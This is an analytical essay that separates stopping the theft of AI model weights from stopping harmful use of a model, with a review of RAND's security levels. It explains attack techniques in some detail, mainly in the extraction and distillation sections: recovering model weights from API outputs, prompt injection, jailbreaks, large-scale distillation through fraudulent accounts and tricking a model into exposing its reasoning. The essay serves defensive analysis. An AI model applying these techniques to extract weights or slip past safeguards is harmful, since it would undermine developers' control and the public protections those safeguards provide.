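# Keeping AI model weights from being copied and preventing harmful use of the model: two separate security goals

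## What it means to steal a model and what it means to misuse one

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, keep most of them on servers they control and sell access over the internet. One risk for these developers is that someone may steal a copy of the model. A separate risk is that someone may use the model to do serious harm while it remains on the developer's servers. The word "security" often covers protection against both, but a developer that has dealt well with one may have done very little about the other.

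### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Someone who steals a model takes a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights are the strengths of the connections between a neural network's nodes, and that they play a large part in determining what the model produces in response to a given input. During training, the developer adjusts them over and over using large amounts of data. Once the model is in service, the same file handles millions of requests without changing, which *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, gives as one reason the file is so exposed.

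The file is large, but using it is cheap compared with making it. The research organisation RAND's 2024 report on weight security put frontier models at terabytes of storage and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Whoever holds the file avoids the training cost and needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

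Customers use the model without receiving its weights. Their software sends a request to an interface called an API, and the developer's servers run the model on the request and send back the output. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on the customer's examples, but the altered weights still stay with the developer. Bengio and colleagues place these arrangements on a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and APIs, to open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, there is no point in guarding a particular copy.

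An API can control how a model is used because a model is both information and a tool. Shevlane (2022) draws this distinction in *Structured Access*: the information is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and the tool does useful work when run on the right computer. An API lets people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file. Publishing only part of the information works badly by comparison. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive outputs and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction, so no partial release could have allowed only the good uses.

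### The two goals

Weight confidentiality means preventing anyone unauthorised from obtaining a copy of the weights or a working equivalent. Safe use means preventing anyone from causing serious harm with a model that its developer still holds.

Access is authorised when the developer has granted it, whether to a customer, partner, contractor or employee, and it covers only what was granted. A customer with an API account has no permission to see the weights file, and an engineer who may load the weights onto a server may not take a copy home. The definition includes the words "working equivalent" because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of a model, or train an imitation of it, from its answers alone.

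Safe use of a model depends on the developer's safeguards against harmful use. Some are in the weights, since training can make a model refuse certain requests. Others surround the model, such as classifiers (separate models that read requests or outputs and flag or block the dangerous ones), rules about who may open an account, and monitoring of account activity. A thief who copies the weights leaves the surrounding safeguards behind on the developer's servers. The copied model would still refuse those requests at first, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove the refusals and redistribute an unconstrained version.

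At least one developer plans for the two goals separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in its version of 19 October 2026, has one area called "Security", which covers preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models, and another called "Safeguards", which covers preventing dangerous use, both through its products and inside the company. Each area has its own targets. For security, Anthropic aims to harden its internal systems at many small points by 1 July 2027. For safeguards, it aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that needs little or no human involvement to investigate attacks by users. Anthropic's "Security" is broader than weight confidentiality because it includes sabotage, which can ruin a model without anyone copying it.

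### Why the classic aims of information security miss misuse

Information security had three standard aims long before there were model weights to protect. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, which governs the information systems of federal agencies, defines them. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access for those entitled to it. The glossary entry *security objective* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists only these three.

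Keeping the weights secret is a matter of confidentiality, but preventing misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a paying customer, who is entitled to use a model, asks it for help attacking a water utility and gets it. The system has still worked properly by the standards of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The customer saw only outputs, which the account allowed, the conversation didn't change the weights, and other customers got their answers on time.

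A security team could properly log the water utility case as an incident, because the customer broke the terms of service and the statute's definition of an "incident" includes violations of acceptable use policies. The statute also describes information security as protection against unauthorised "use", among other things, which gives some support for treating the customer as an unauthorised user. But it lists unauthorised use as something to prevent *in order to* provide confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three remained intact here. The breach of policy gives the developer grounds to act against the customer, but it does not make the harm to the utility a loss of any of the three.

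Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran into the same gap when they classified attacks on AI systems for NIST. For generative AI, they kept availability and integrity, put unauthorised access to a model's weights under privacy, and added a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", which means deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Separating this goal from the others seems right, because the restrictions include those meant to keep a system's outputs from harming other people. Many of the techniques serve the other goals as well, however, and the authors could perhaps have stretched integrity to cover misuse, since they define an integrity violation as forcing a system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants.

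Even the added category is narrower than safe use, because it requires an attacker who circumvents something. A customer whose requests look ordinary and trigger no restriction falls outside it, but may still do great harm with the answers.

### One developer, four outcomes

A developer can prevent theft of its model's weights but fail to prevent misuse of the model, or the reverse. Suppose a company called Larkfield sells API access to a frontier model that is especially good at writing software. The weights may or may not be stolen, and people may use the model harmlessly or harmfully, which makes four combinations.

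| | Harmless use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights kept** | A hospital group uses the API to summarise letters between doctors. | A customer spreads a project over forty ordinary-looking requests, assembles code that shuts down a water utility's pumps, and runs it. |
| **Weights copied** | An engineer leaves for a rival and takes the file along. The rival uses the model to answer billing questions. | A criminal group breaks in, copies the file, trains the refusals away and writes ransomware with the result. |

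Larkfield met both goals with the hospital group, but with the water utility it fully met only weight confidentiality and failed at safe use. Nobody copied the weights, so an auditor who looked only for signs of theft would have found no problem that week. Spending more to protect the weights would not have kept the utility's pumps running.

The engineer's case is the reverse. Larkfield has lost the product of its whole training investment. *CloakLM* notes that a competitor can serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, which eliminates the original provider's advantage. No one has been physically harmed, and the model on Larkfield's own servers is still being used safely, but the rival now decides how the copy is used. The copy will stay harmless only as long as the rival wants it to and guards the file better than Larkfield did.

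The ransomware attack resulted from Larkfield's failure to keep its weights confidential. The serious harm that followed doesn't show that the company also failed at preventing misuse. Its classifiers and account checks may have worked faultlessly all year. The criminals never sent a request to Larkfield's API, so better monitoring of customers would have made no difference.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

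The two failures also leave the developer in different positions, because after a theft it can do little about the copy. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose files developers give away on purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and that this deters many casual users. A takedown does not affect people who have already stored the file or posted it elsewhere, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Shevlane adds that files are easily passed on, so the people who end up with a model may not be the ones who first received it.

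A stolen model would probably be more dangerous than one its developer chose to publish. A developer that plans to publish a model can test it first and remove dangerous material from its training data, whereas a thief gets a model built for use behind safeguards. Thieves also lack a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy because it runs on other people's machines.

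Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as a theft. The difference matters little for weight confidentiality, because someone unauthorised has the file either way.

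A developer can do far more about a misused account than about stolen weights. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on how easily people can redirect a model's behaviour, notes that a provider who offers only an API keeps control of the weights and the software that runs them, can watch for misuse, and can change its safeguards over time. According to Shevlane, the provider can also require users to log in, ban those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Once Larkfield learned about the pumps, it could close the account the same afternoon, search its records for other accounts that sent similar requests, and block such requests for every customer.

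Anthropic reports coordinated and sophisticated attempts to use its systems for espionage. It says that blocking individual outputs isn't enough to stop them, and that doing so can require investigating patterns across many users and interactions. A banned customer can also come back under another name. The developer can investigate only because the requests pass through its own servers.

Closing the account lets Larkfield refuse further requests, but it cannot recall the forty replies it has already sent. The pumps have already stopped, and the customer still has the code. Shevlane's observation that nobody can take back information once they have shared it was about models, but it also applies to a model's answers.

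## What the RAND report on weight security covers and leaves out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five security levels that a developer can use to judge how well it protects its weights. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, while SL5 should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. All five levels concern theft of the weights rather than misuse of the model.

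### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND limited its study to the "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" of frontier models. "Mimicry" covers the two attacks that need only a model's answers, which are reconstructing its weights (model extraction) and training an imitation (distillation). The study's scope therefore includes theft by customers. But the same chapter lists "guarding against the misuse of legitimate APIs" among several issues that RAND considered important but did not address.

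RAND focused on weights partly because they take so many resources to produce. Training a frontier model requires a lot of computing power and data, as well as improvements in algorithms. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 would have taken a single processor thousands of years, and the model's training data is rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes. Someone who steals the weights gets the result in one file without having to supply any of this.

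RAND also thought that weights were easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The weights file is very large, which makes copying it easier to notice, and few people who work with a model need to read the file freely. Most can use an interface that returns answers without letting them copy the weights.

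Both reasons compare the weights with other things a spy might steal. They explain why RAND studied weights rather than training data, but they give little reason for studying theft rather than misuse. RAND comes closest to justifying that choice when it remarks that a thief can abuse a model without restrictions or monitoring, which implies that a customer faces some of both. This is a fair reason to worry more about a thief than about a customer with the same skill and intentions, but it doesn't show that the restrictions on customers work. RAND's stated reason for narrowing the study was the size of the subject.

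### The other exclusions

RAND states most of its exclusions in the scope chapter and the rest in the chapter on attacks, so a reader who skips to the security levels will miss nearly all of them.

| What RAND left out | Where | RAND's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the architecture, training data and source code | Scope chapter | Crucial to a system's overall security, but beyond the report's purview |
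| The model's integrity and availability | Scope chapter; the appendices repeat the point for integrity | Important, and a separate goal |
| Misuse of legitimate APIs | Scope chapter | Important |
| Limiting the harm after a theft | Scope chapter | Important |
| Models that anyone can download | Scope chapter | No value in securing particular copies |
| Action by governments and outside researchers | Scope chapter | Could help, but the report addresses developers |
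| Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from | Chapter on attacks | Less likely to form part of a theft |
| Prompt injection that does not lead to code execution | Chapter on attacks | Less likely to form part of a theft |

The last row, prompt injection, shows how RAND decided which attacks to include. Prompt injection means writing an input that makes a model behave in a way its operator did not intend. One of RAND's examples is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker wrote questions that led the model to produce code exposing the application's internal settings. RAND included this kind of attack because an intruder who can run code on a developer's servers may be able to get closer to the weights. Using the same technique only to obtain instructions for a crime would fall outside the study.

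RAND treated integrity the same way. Its report covered tampering with a model's behaviour only when this could help someone steal the weights, for instance by disabling a model that screens network traffic for attacks. For SL3 systems, RAND also recommended that developers regularly compare their security software with a trusted copy to catch unauthorised changes. It noted that developers could extend this check to protect the integrity of the whole system, but recommended it only for the software that keeps the weights confidential.

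### How RAND built the levels

The levels rest mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six information security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and the press.

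The RAND report sorts attackers into five grades, called operational capacity categories and numbered OC1 to OC5. It also lists 38 ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. An attack made the list if the researchers found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. It could also qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several knew of real cases that were not public.

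The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each grade of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic, widely available defences. A score of 1 meant that a single operation had at most a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 per cent. An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker steal weights, even as one step among many. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND described the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than true averages.

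RAND generally used these scores to put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. For example, getting an agent hired as an employee scored 1 for the three weakest grades of attacker, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defences against it belong at SL4. Bribery scored 4 for OC3, so defences against it belong at SL3. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, because defences affect one another and a good system has spare layers in case one fails.

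| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Resources behind such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| **SL2** | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but access to sensitive systems |
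| **SL4** | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations (OC4) | A hundred people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover |
| **SL5** | The most capable states in their top-priority operations (OC5) | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND worded the definitions cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart all or most of the attackers its level is defined against. For SL5, RAND required only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it thought no developer could reach that level yet. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously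 hinder an OC5 operation.

Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for a system of that kind. The benchmark is one way for a developer to achieve the result set out in the level's definition.

### Why a level does not cover a paying customer

The definitions of the security levels never mention weights. SL3, for example, is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. The attackers' goal is given in the scoring, where success meant progress towards stealing weights. A security level is therefore a prediction about how an attempted theft would turn out, given the strength of the thief.

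This scale does not cover the Larkfield customer who attacked the water utility. RAND graded attackers by the money, skill, time and prior access they could bring to a theft, but the customer got access to the model by paying for it and did not need to steal the weights. If Larkfield moved from SL2 to SL4, it would isolate the servers that store the weights, post more guards and give fewer employees access to the weights, but the customer could still send requests.

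RAND acknowledged this limit when describing its strongest form of storage. At SL5, it proposed keeping the weights of models in service inside tamper-resistant hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but never output the weights. It judged this far more robust than the report's other approaches, but added that the approach "does not protect against abuse of legitimate APIs". For that, RAND referred readers to two later parts of the SL5 benchmark. One restricts outside connections to the isolated network. The other requires that the model's running time not depend on the values of the weights, so that nobody can infer them from how long an answer takes. By "abuse", RAND probably meant using an API to extract weights, since neither measure would have stopped the customer from assembling code to attack the pumps.

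### Why readers might think the levels cover misuse

The subtitle of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is *Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*. *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions misuse in its introduction as one of the general risks of AI, but connects it to its recommendations mainly as something that follows a theft. Its conclusion warns that little prevents a malicious actor who has the weights from misusing the model. The subtitle is accurate in that preventing the theft prevents this misuse, but someone who saw only the cover could reasonably expect advice on dangerous customers. The online shop's description of the report has the same ambiguity. It gives "theft and misuse" as the reason for protecting models, then describes the report's subject as protecting weights from theft.

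The benchmarks are a better reason for confusing the two goals, because some of their measures do address harmful use. According to Appendix B, a developer at SL3 should monitor users' queries and block malicious ones. These include attempts to break into the system and attempts to copy the model by distillation or similar means, which are both relevant to theft. They also include queries about dangerous content and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. The developer should look for unusual patterns across all of a user's sessions and across all users, and suspend accounts in severe cases.

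Blocking dangerous queries directly helps prevent harmful use, but RAND did not explain why it included this measure in a benchmark for protecting weights. RAND may have reasoned that a developer already monitoring its traffic for distillation could also check for dangerous queries. It may also have seen a jailbreak as a possible step towards running code on the developer's servers.

SL3 also includes a limit on inferences (runs of the model to produce output), which has a clearer purpose. RAND wanted developers to cap how fast any one set of login details can get output from the model, and calculated that even at 100 tokens per second an attacker would probably need months to extract all the weights. Such a cap would hardly inconvenience Larkfield's customer, who could receive all forty replies in less than 14 minutes if they averaged 2,000 tokens each.

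Adversarial input detection is harder to assign to one goal. At SL3, a separate component, possibly another AI model, should detect and block adversarial inputs, but RAND did not specify what an attacker might use them to achieve. At SL4, a similar component should check outputs for signs of malicious activity. Either component could protect the weights or prevent harmful use, depending on what the developer builds it to recognise. RAND considered these components and the cap on inferences less reliable than most of its other measures because the techniques were new and changing quickly.

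A developer that adopts the whole SL3 benchmark will therefore do some screening for dangerous requests. But a claim to have reached SL3 doesn't prove that the developer screens requests, because RAND allowed that a developer might meet a level's goals by somewhat different means. The benchmark also doesn't set a share of dangerous requests that the screening must catch. RAND recommended that outside testers at SL3 pay special attention to the interface to the weights and the system that controls access to it. Anyone who wants to know whether the screening works will need separate evidence.

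### How later work has moved the boundary

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to algorithmic insights, which the earlier report had largely set aside. These are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture, a way of cleaning training data or a method of running finished models faster. They are hard to contain because, as RAND noted in 2024 when it left architecture out of its report, a very valuable idea may be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The 2026 paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and systems hold the complete idea.

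The new study drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. One of the six is elicitation, in which someone draws information out of an employee in conversation. Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

This work, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, added insights as an asset to protect but kept the same goal of preventing loss of confidentiality. It considered integrity and availability only where they affect confidentiality. It also renamed RAND's original grades weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and called the new ones insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). A company might choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go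 after the weights. The new names are an improvement because each one identifies what the developer is protecting.

Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, later proposed a national programme to reach SL5. As described in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, it would protect America's strategic AI assets from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. This extends SL5 to integrity and availability, which the original report excluded.

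*AI Security Priorities* has a much wider scope. Its authors, who include Nevo and other contributors to the two RAND reports, define AI security as the challenges, capabilities and practices that arise where AI and cybersecurity meet. Their definition covers protecting weights, but also using AI to defend computer systems and containing AI agents that might act maliciously. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence.)

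The authors consulted more than 20 experts to decide what the field should do first. They interviewed senior figures to collect ideas, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored them. Seven more experts rated how difficult each idea would be to carry out. The authors ranked the ideas by importance, based on the average of the experts' ratings, and by cost-effectiveness, which weighed importance against the effort required and the work already under way.

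| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets | A shared hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing (hardware that shields data during processing) | Risk management for AI agents |
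| 5 | Research on getting AI to write more secure code | Studying how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | A tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
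| 9 | Formal verification (mathematical proof) of security properties | A standard set of terms |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-supported background checks for sensitive staff |

Projects to protect weights rank high among the most important priorities, including fourth and eighth, but neither of those two is among the ten most cost-effective. Tamper-proof hardware may be worth having even if it is slow and difficult to build.

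No entry in either list is specifically about stopping customers from using a model to cause harm. Permission rules for agents come close, since they limit what an agent can do on anyone's behalf, and the analysis of AI's effects on society could help a developer decide which uses to worry about. The entry for the hardware module mentions protecting weights against "theft or misuse", words that also appear together in RAND's subtitle. So although the lists cover far more under "AI security" than RAND's report does, a developer would still need to look elsewhere for most of its plan for safe use.

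The rankings are best read as the opinions of a small, well-informed group. Three of the authors disclose a commercial interest in the results. They work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and two of them founded it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the priorities include both services it sells. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured those with something to gain. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot remove the influence of the people who designed the exercise.

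### Was the narrow scope a mistake?

RAND had good reasons to keep its framework narrow. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation set its own requirements. That may suit a company whose failures would hurt only itself, but companies can disagree widely about what it takes to stop the same attacker. RAND argued that such disagreement becomes a problem when a failure could harm the public. A framework for one kind of system can also give more concrete advice because the systems have more in common. RAND's examples of such frameworks include the US federal standard for cryptographic modules.

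The focus on theft also made the scoring possible. An expert can estimate whether a bribe or a stolen password would bring an attacker closer to the weights. Harmful use would be much harder to reduce to a single score, because the same answer about pump controls might help a maintenance engineer or a saboteur.

The objection is that readers treat a framework for preventing the theft of model weights as a standard for security as a whole. RAND tried to prevent this by describing its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warning that an overly prescriptive framework can lead an organisation to focus on a ready-made list instead of its own needs.

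Some readers have still stretched the report's scope. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Picking AI's Brain*, says attackers can use the 38 vectors to obtain a model's training data as well as its weights. Many of the attacks probably would work against training data, but RAND did not score them for that purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, calls the report a blueprint for protecting weights from "theft and misuse" without explaining that the misuse in question mostly follows a theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns RAND's highest level into an actual standard for AI data centres, so the term "SL5" may well now refer to that standard rather than to RAND's benchmark, which had only one goal.

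These examples show that people describe the levels loosely, but not that any developer has neglected its safeguards because it had a good security level, which would be much more serious. The report's narrow scope seems defensible, and most of the confusion comes from using a general name, "security level", for a specific kind of protection. A developer can avoid this by stating what the level covers, for example "SL3 against theft of our weights", and reporting separately on how it prevents harmful use.

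## Deciding which goal a threat belongs to

RAND's security levels cover only theft of the weights, so a developer that relies on them needs a way to tell which threats count as theft. Four questions sort most cases:

1. What does the attacker hold afterwards: a copy of the weights, an imitation of the model, or only some of its outputs?
2. Did the developer authorise the access?
3. Can the developer still see the use and stop it?
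4. Is there a malicious person at all?

Which goal a threat belongs to depends mostly on what the attacker ends up with. If the attacker has a copy of the model, or an imitation good enough to replace it, the developer has failed at weight confidentiality. If the attacker has only the model's outputs, and someone does serious harm with them, the developer has failed at preventing harmful use.

Whether access was authorised shows which defences could have helped. A locked server room may stop a burglar, but it won't stop a customer from misusing the model, because customers don't need to enter the room. The developer can do more in response if it can still see how the model is being used. It also matters whether a malicious person was involved, because security plans usually assume one, but a model can do harm without one.

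The ransomware criminals hold an unauthorised copy of Larkfield's model weights and can use it without Larkfield seeing, so weight confidentiality failed. The water utility's attacker used a valid account that Larkfield could close and obtained only the model's outputs, so safe use failed. Both meant harm, so an attacker's intent doesn't show which goal a threat belongs to.

### Extraction, or working out weights from answers

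Model extraction is harder to assign to one goal because the attacker uses an ordinary account but obtains weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this was possible with commercial language models. They attacked several of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

A language model chooses each token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The scores for a prompt *p* are W·g(*p*), where g(*p*) is the list of *h* internal numbers and W is the last layer, a table of weights with one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. In LLaMA 65B, an open model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192.

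Every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* patterns, whatever the prompt, and because *h* is smaller than *l*, the scores can't vary freely. Once an attacker has collected slightly more than *h* lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists gives the model's width, *h*. Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, where they could check the answer. With Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists stopped rising at almost exactly 2,048.

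From the same lists, an attacker can also recover the last layer, W, in a scrambled form W·G, where G is an unknown *h* by *h* table of numbers. The researchers proved that, for models of the usual design, no attacker can recover W exactly from the scores. Commercial APIs did not show customers the full scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them from optional features that OpenAI and Google offered for other purposes.

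The team spent under $20 to recover the widths (1,024 and 2,048) and the whole last layers of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models. It also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed those widths and asked the team not to publish them. The team estimated that taking the whole last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it.

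Carlini and colleagues recovered nothing below the last layer. In LLaMA 65B that layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent, which is not enough to run the model. They saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers, because the rest of the network lacks the simple linear structure that exposed the last one. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

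Extraction belongs under weight confidentiality, even though every query may come from a valid account, because the attacker wants the weights and gets some of them. In 2024, researchers extracted a small amount of weight information this way and deleted what they took. They said they didn't expect to steal an entire model with this method, and they left open whether extraction was more dangerous than distillation, which attackers could already use.

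### Distillation, or training an imitation

In extraction, the attacker tries to reproduce the original model's answer to every input. Distillation is less demanding because the attacker wants only similar performance on certain tasks and does not need to discover any of the original's weights. To distill a model, the attacker sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. Researchers call the original the teacher and the imitation the student. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

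*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes a small example involving commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere that turn passages of text into lists of numbers for use in search. New models trained on these numbers mimicked the originals accurately and cheaply. One was trained on the outputs of both companies' models, which shows how different an imitation can be from a copy of a model's weights.

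Developers reported much larger campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models with answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that this campaign involved more than 25,000 accounts.

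| Company accused | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes attacks by seven labs based in China since the February disclosure. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), puts the report's total at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models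 it had not released to the general public.

These totals are enormous, but each account can look ordinary. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in June, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts come to about 26 a day for each account, which a busy programmer could easily send. The requests can look harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. RAND has proposed capping the output that one set of login details can obtain, but a cap would do little against someone with 25,000 sets.

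Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run networks of accounts under false identities. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some labs bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which resellers had often saved without those people's knowledge.

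The evidence for who was responsible comes mostly from the accusers. Anthropic said it had matched the February campaigns to particular labs with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it uses them to argue for export controls on chips.

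The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI have made similar accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. This makes the accusations more credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data. China's Commerce Ministry said the US claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

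### Is distillation theft or a breach of terms?

RAND counts distillation as a form of weight theft. The argument for this is that the developer loses the capability that made the weights worth guarding. Mondaq gives a legal version in which the trade secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner has chosen to offer only through controlled access. The distilled model also runs on a competitor's machines, where the original developer can't see or stop its use. Anthropic expects that such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

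The alternative is to treat distillation as a breach of the terms of use. No weights have left the developer's servers, and the developer may have gladly sold the same answers to another customer. The customer broke the agreement by using them to train a rival model. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law. It adds that if every violation of a company's terms counts as theft, "the concept has no limiting principle". *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) similarly finds that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright.

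RAND's reasons for focusing on weights partly support this view. Someone who steals the weights avoids the whole cost of training, but a distiller avoids only part of it, because they still need a model to train and the computing power to train it. Anthropic says that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. The distilled model may also be worse than the original. Daily AI Bites (2026) quotes a White House memo as saying that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks.

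The claim that distillers receive only ordinary answers has become harder to defend. IIPLA's summary of the case against calling distillation theft said there was no evidence that distillers had access to a model's full private reasoning. Anthropic's September report describes labs tricking Claude into revealing reasoning that customers normally see only in summary. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such reasoning between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

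A breach of terms also requires someone who agreed to them. A lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have opened an account. Even when it has, the developer may struggle to prove who acted, under which account and with what intent, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out. Opening thousands of accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, which is more serious than a breach of terms. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) argues that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher and which contracts or statutes limited that access. A company that signs up under its own name and ignores a clause about competing models is therefore in a different position from one that uses a false identity.

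RAND's classification of distillation as theft is more useful for setting protection goals than "breach of terms", because what the developer lost matters more than how the distiller got the answers. This holds only if the student model can replace the original for some important kind of work. Otherwise the distiller has broken the rules without obtaining a working equivalent. The number of exchanges can't show whether the student is a working equivalent, because it measures only the size of the attempt.

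Defending against distillation depends on monitoring customers. A developer that assigns weight confidentiality only to the people who guard its servers may therefore leave nobody responsible for stopping distillation.

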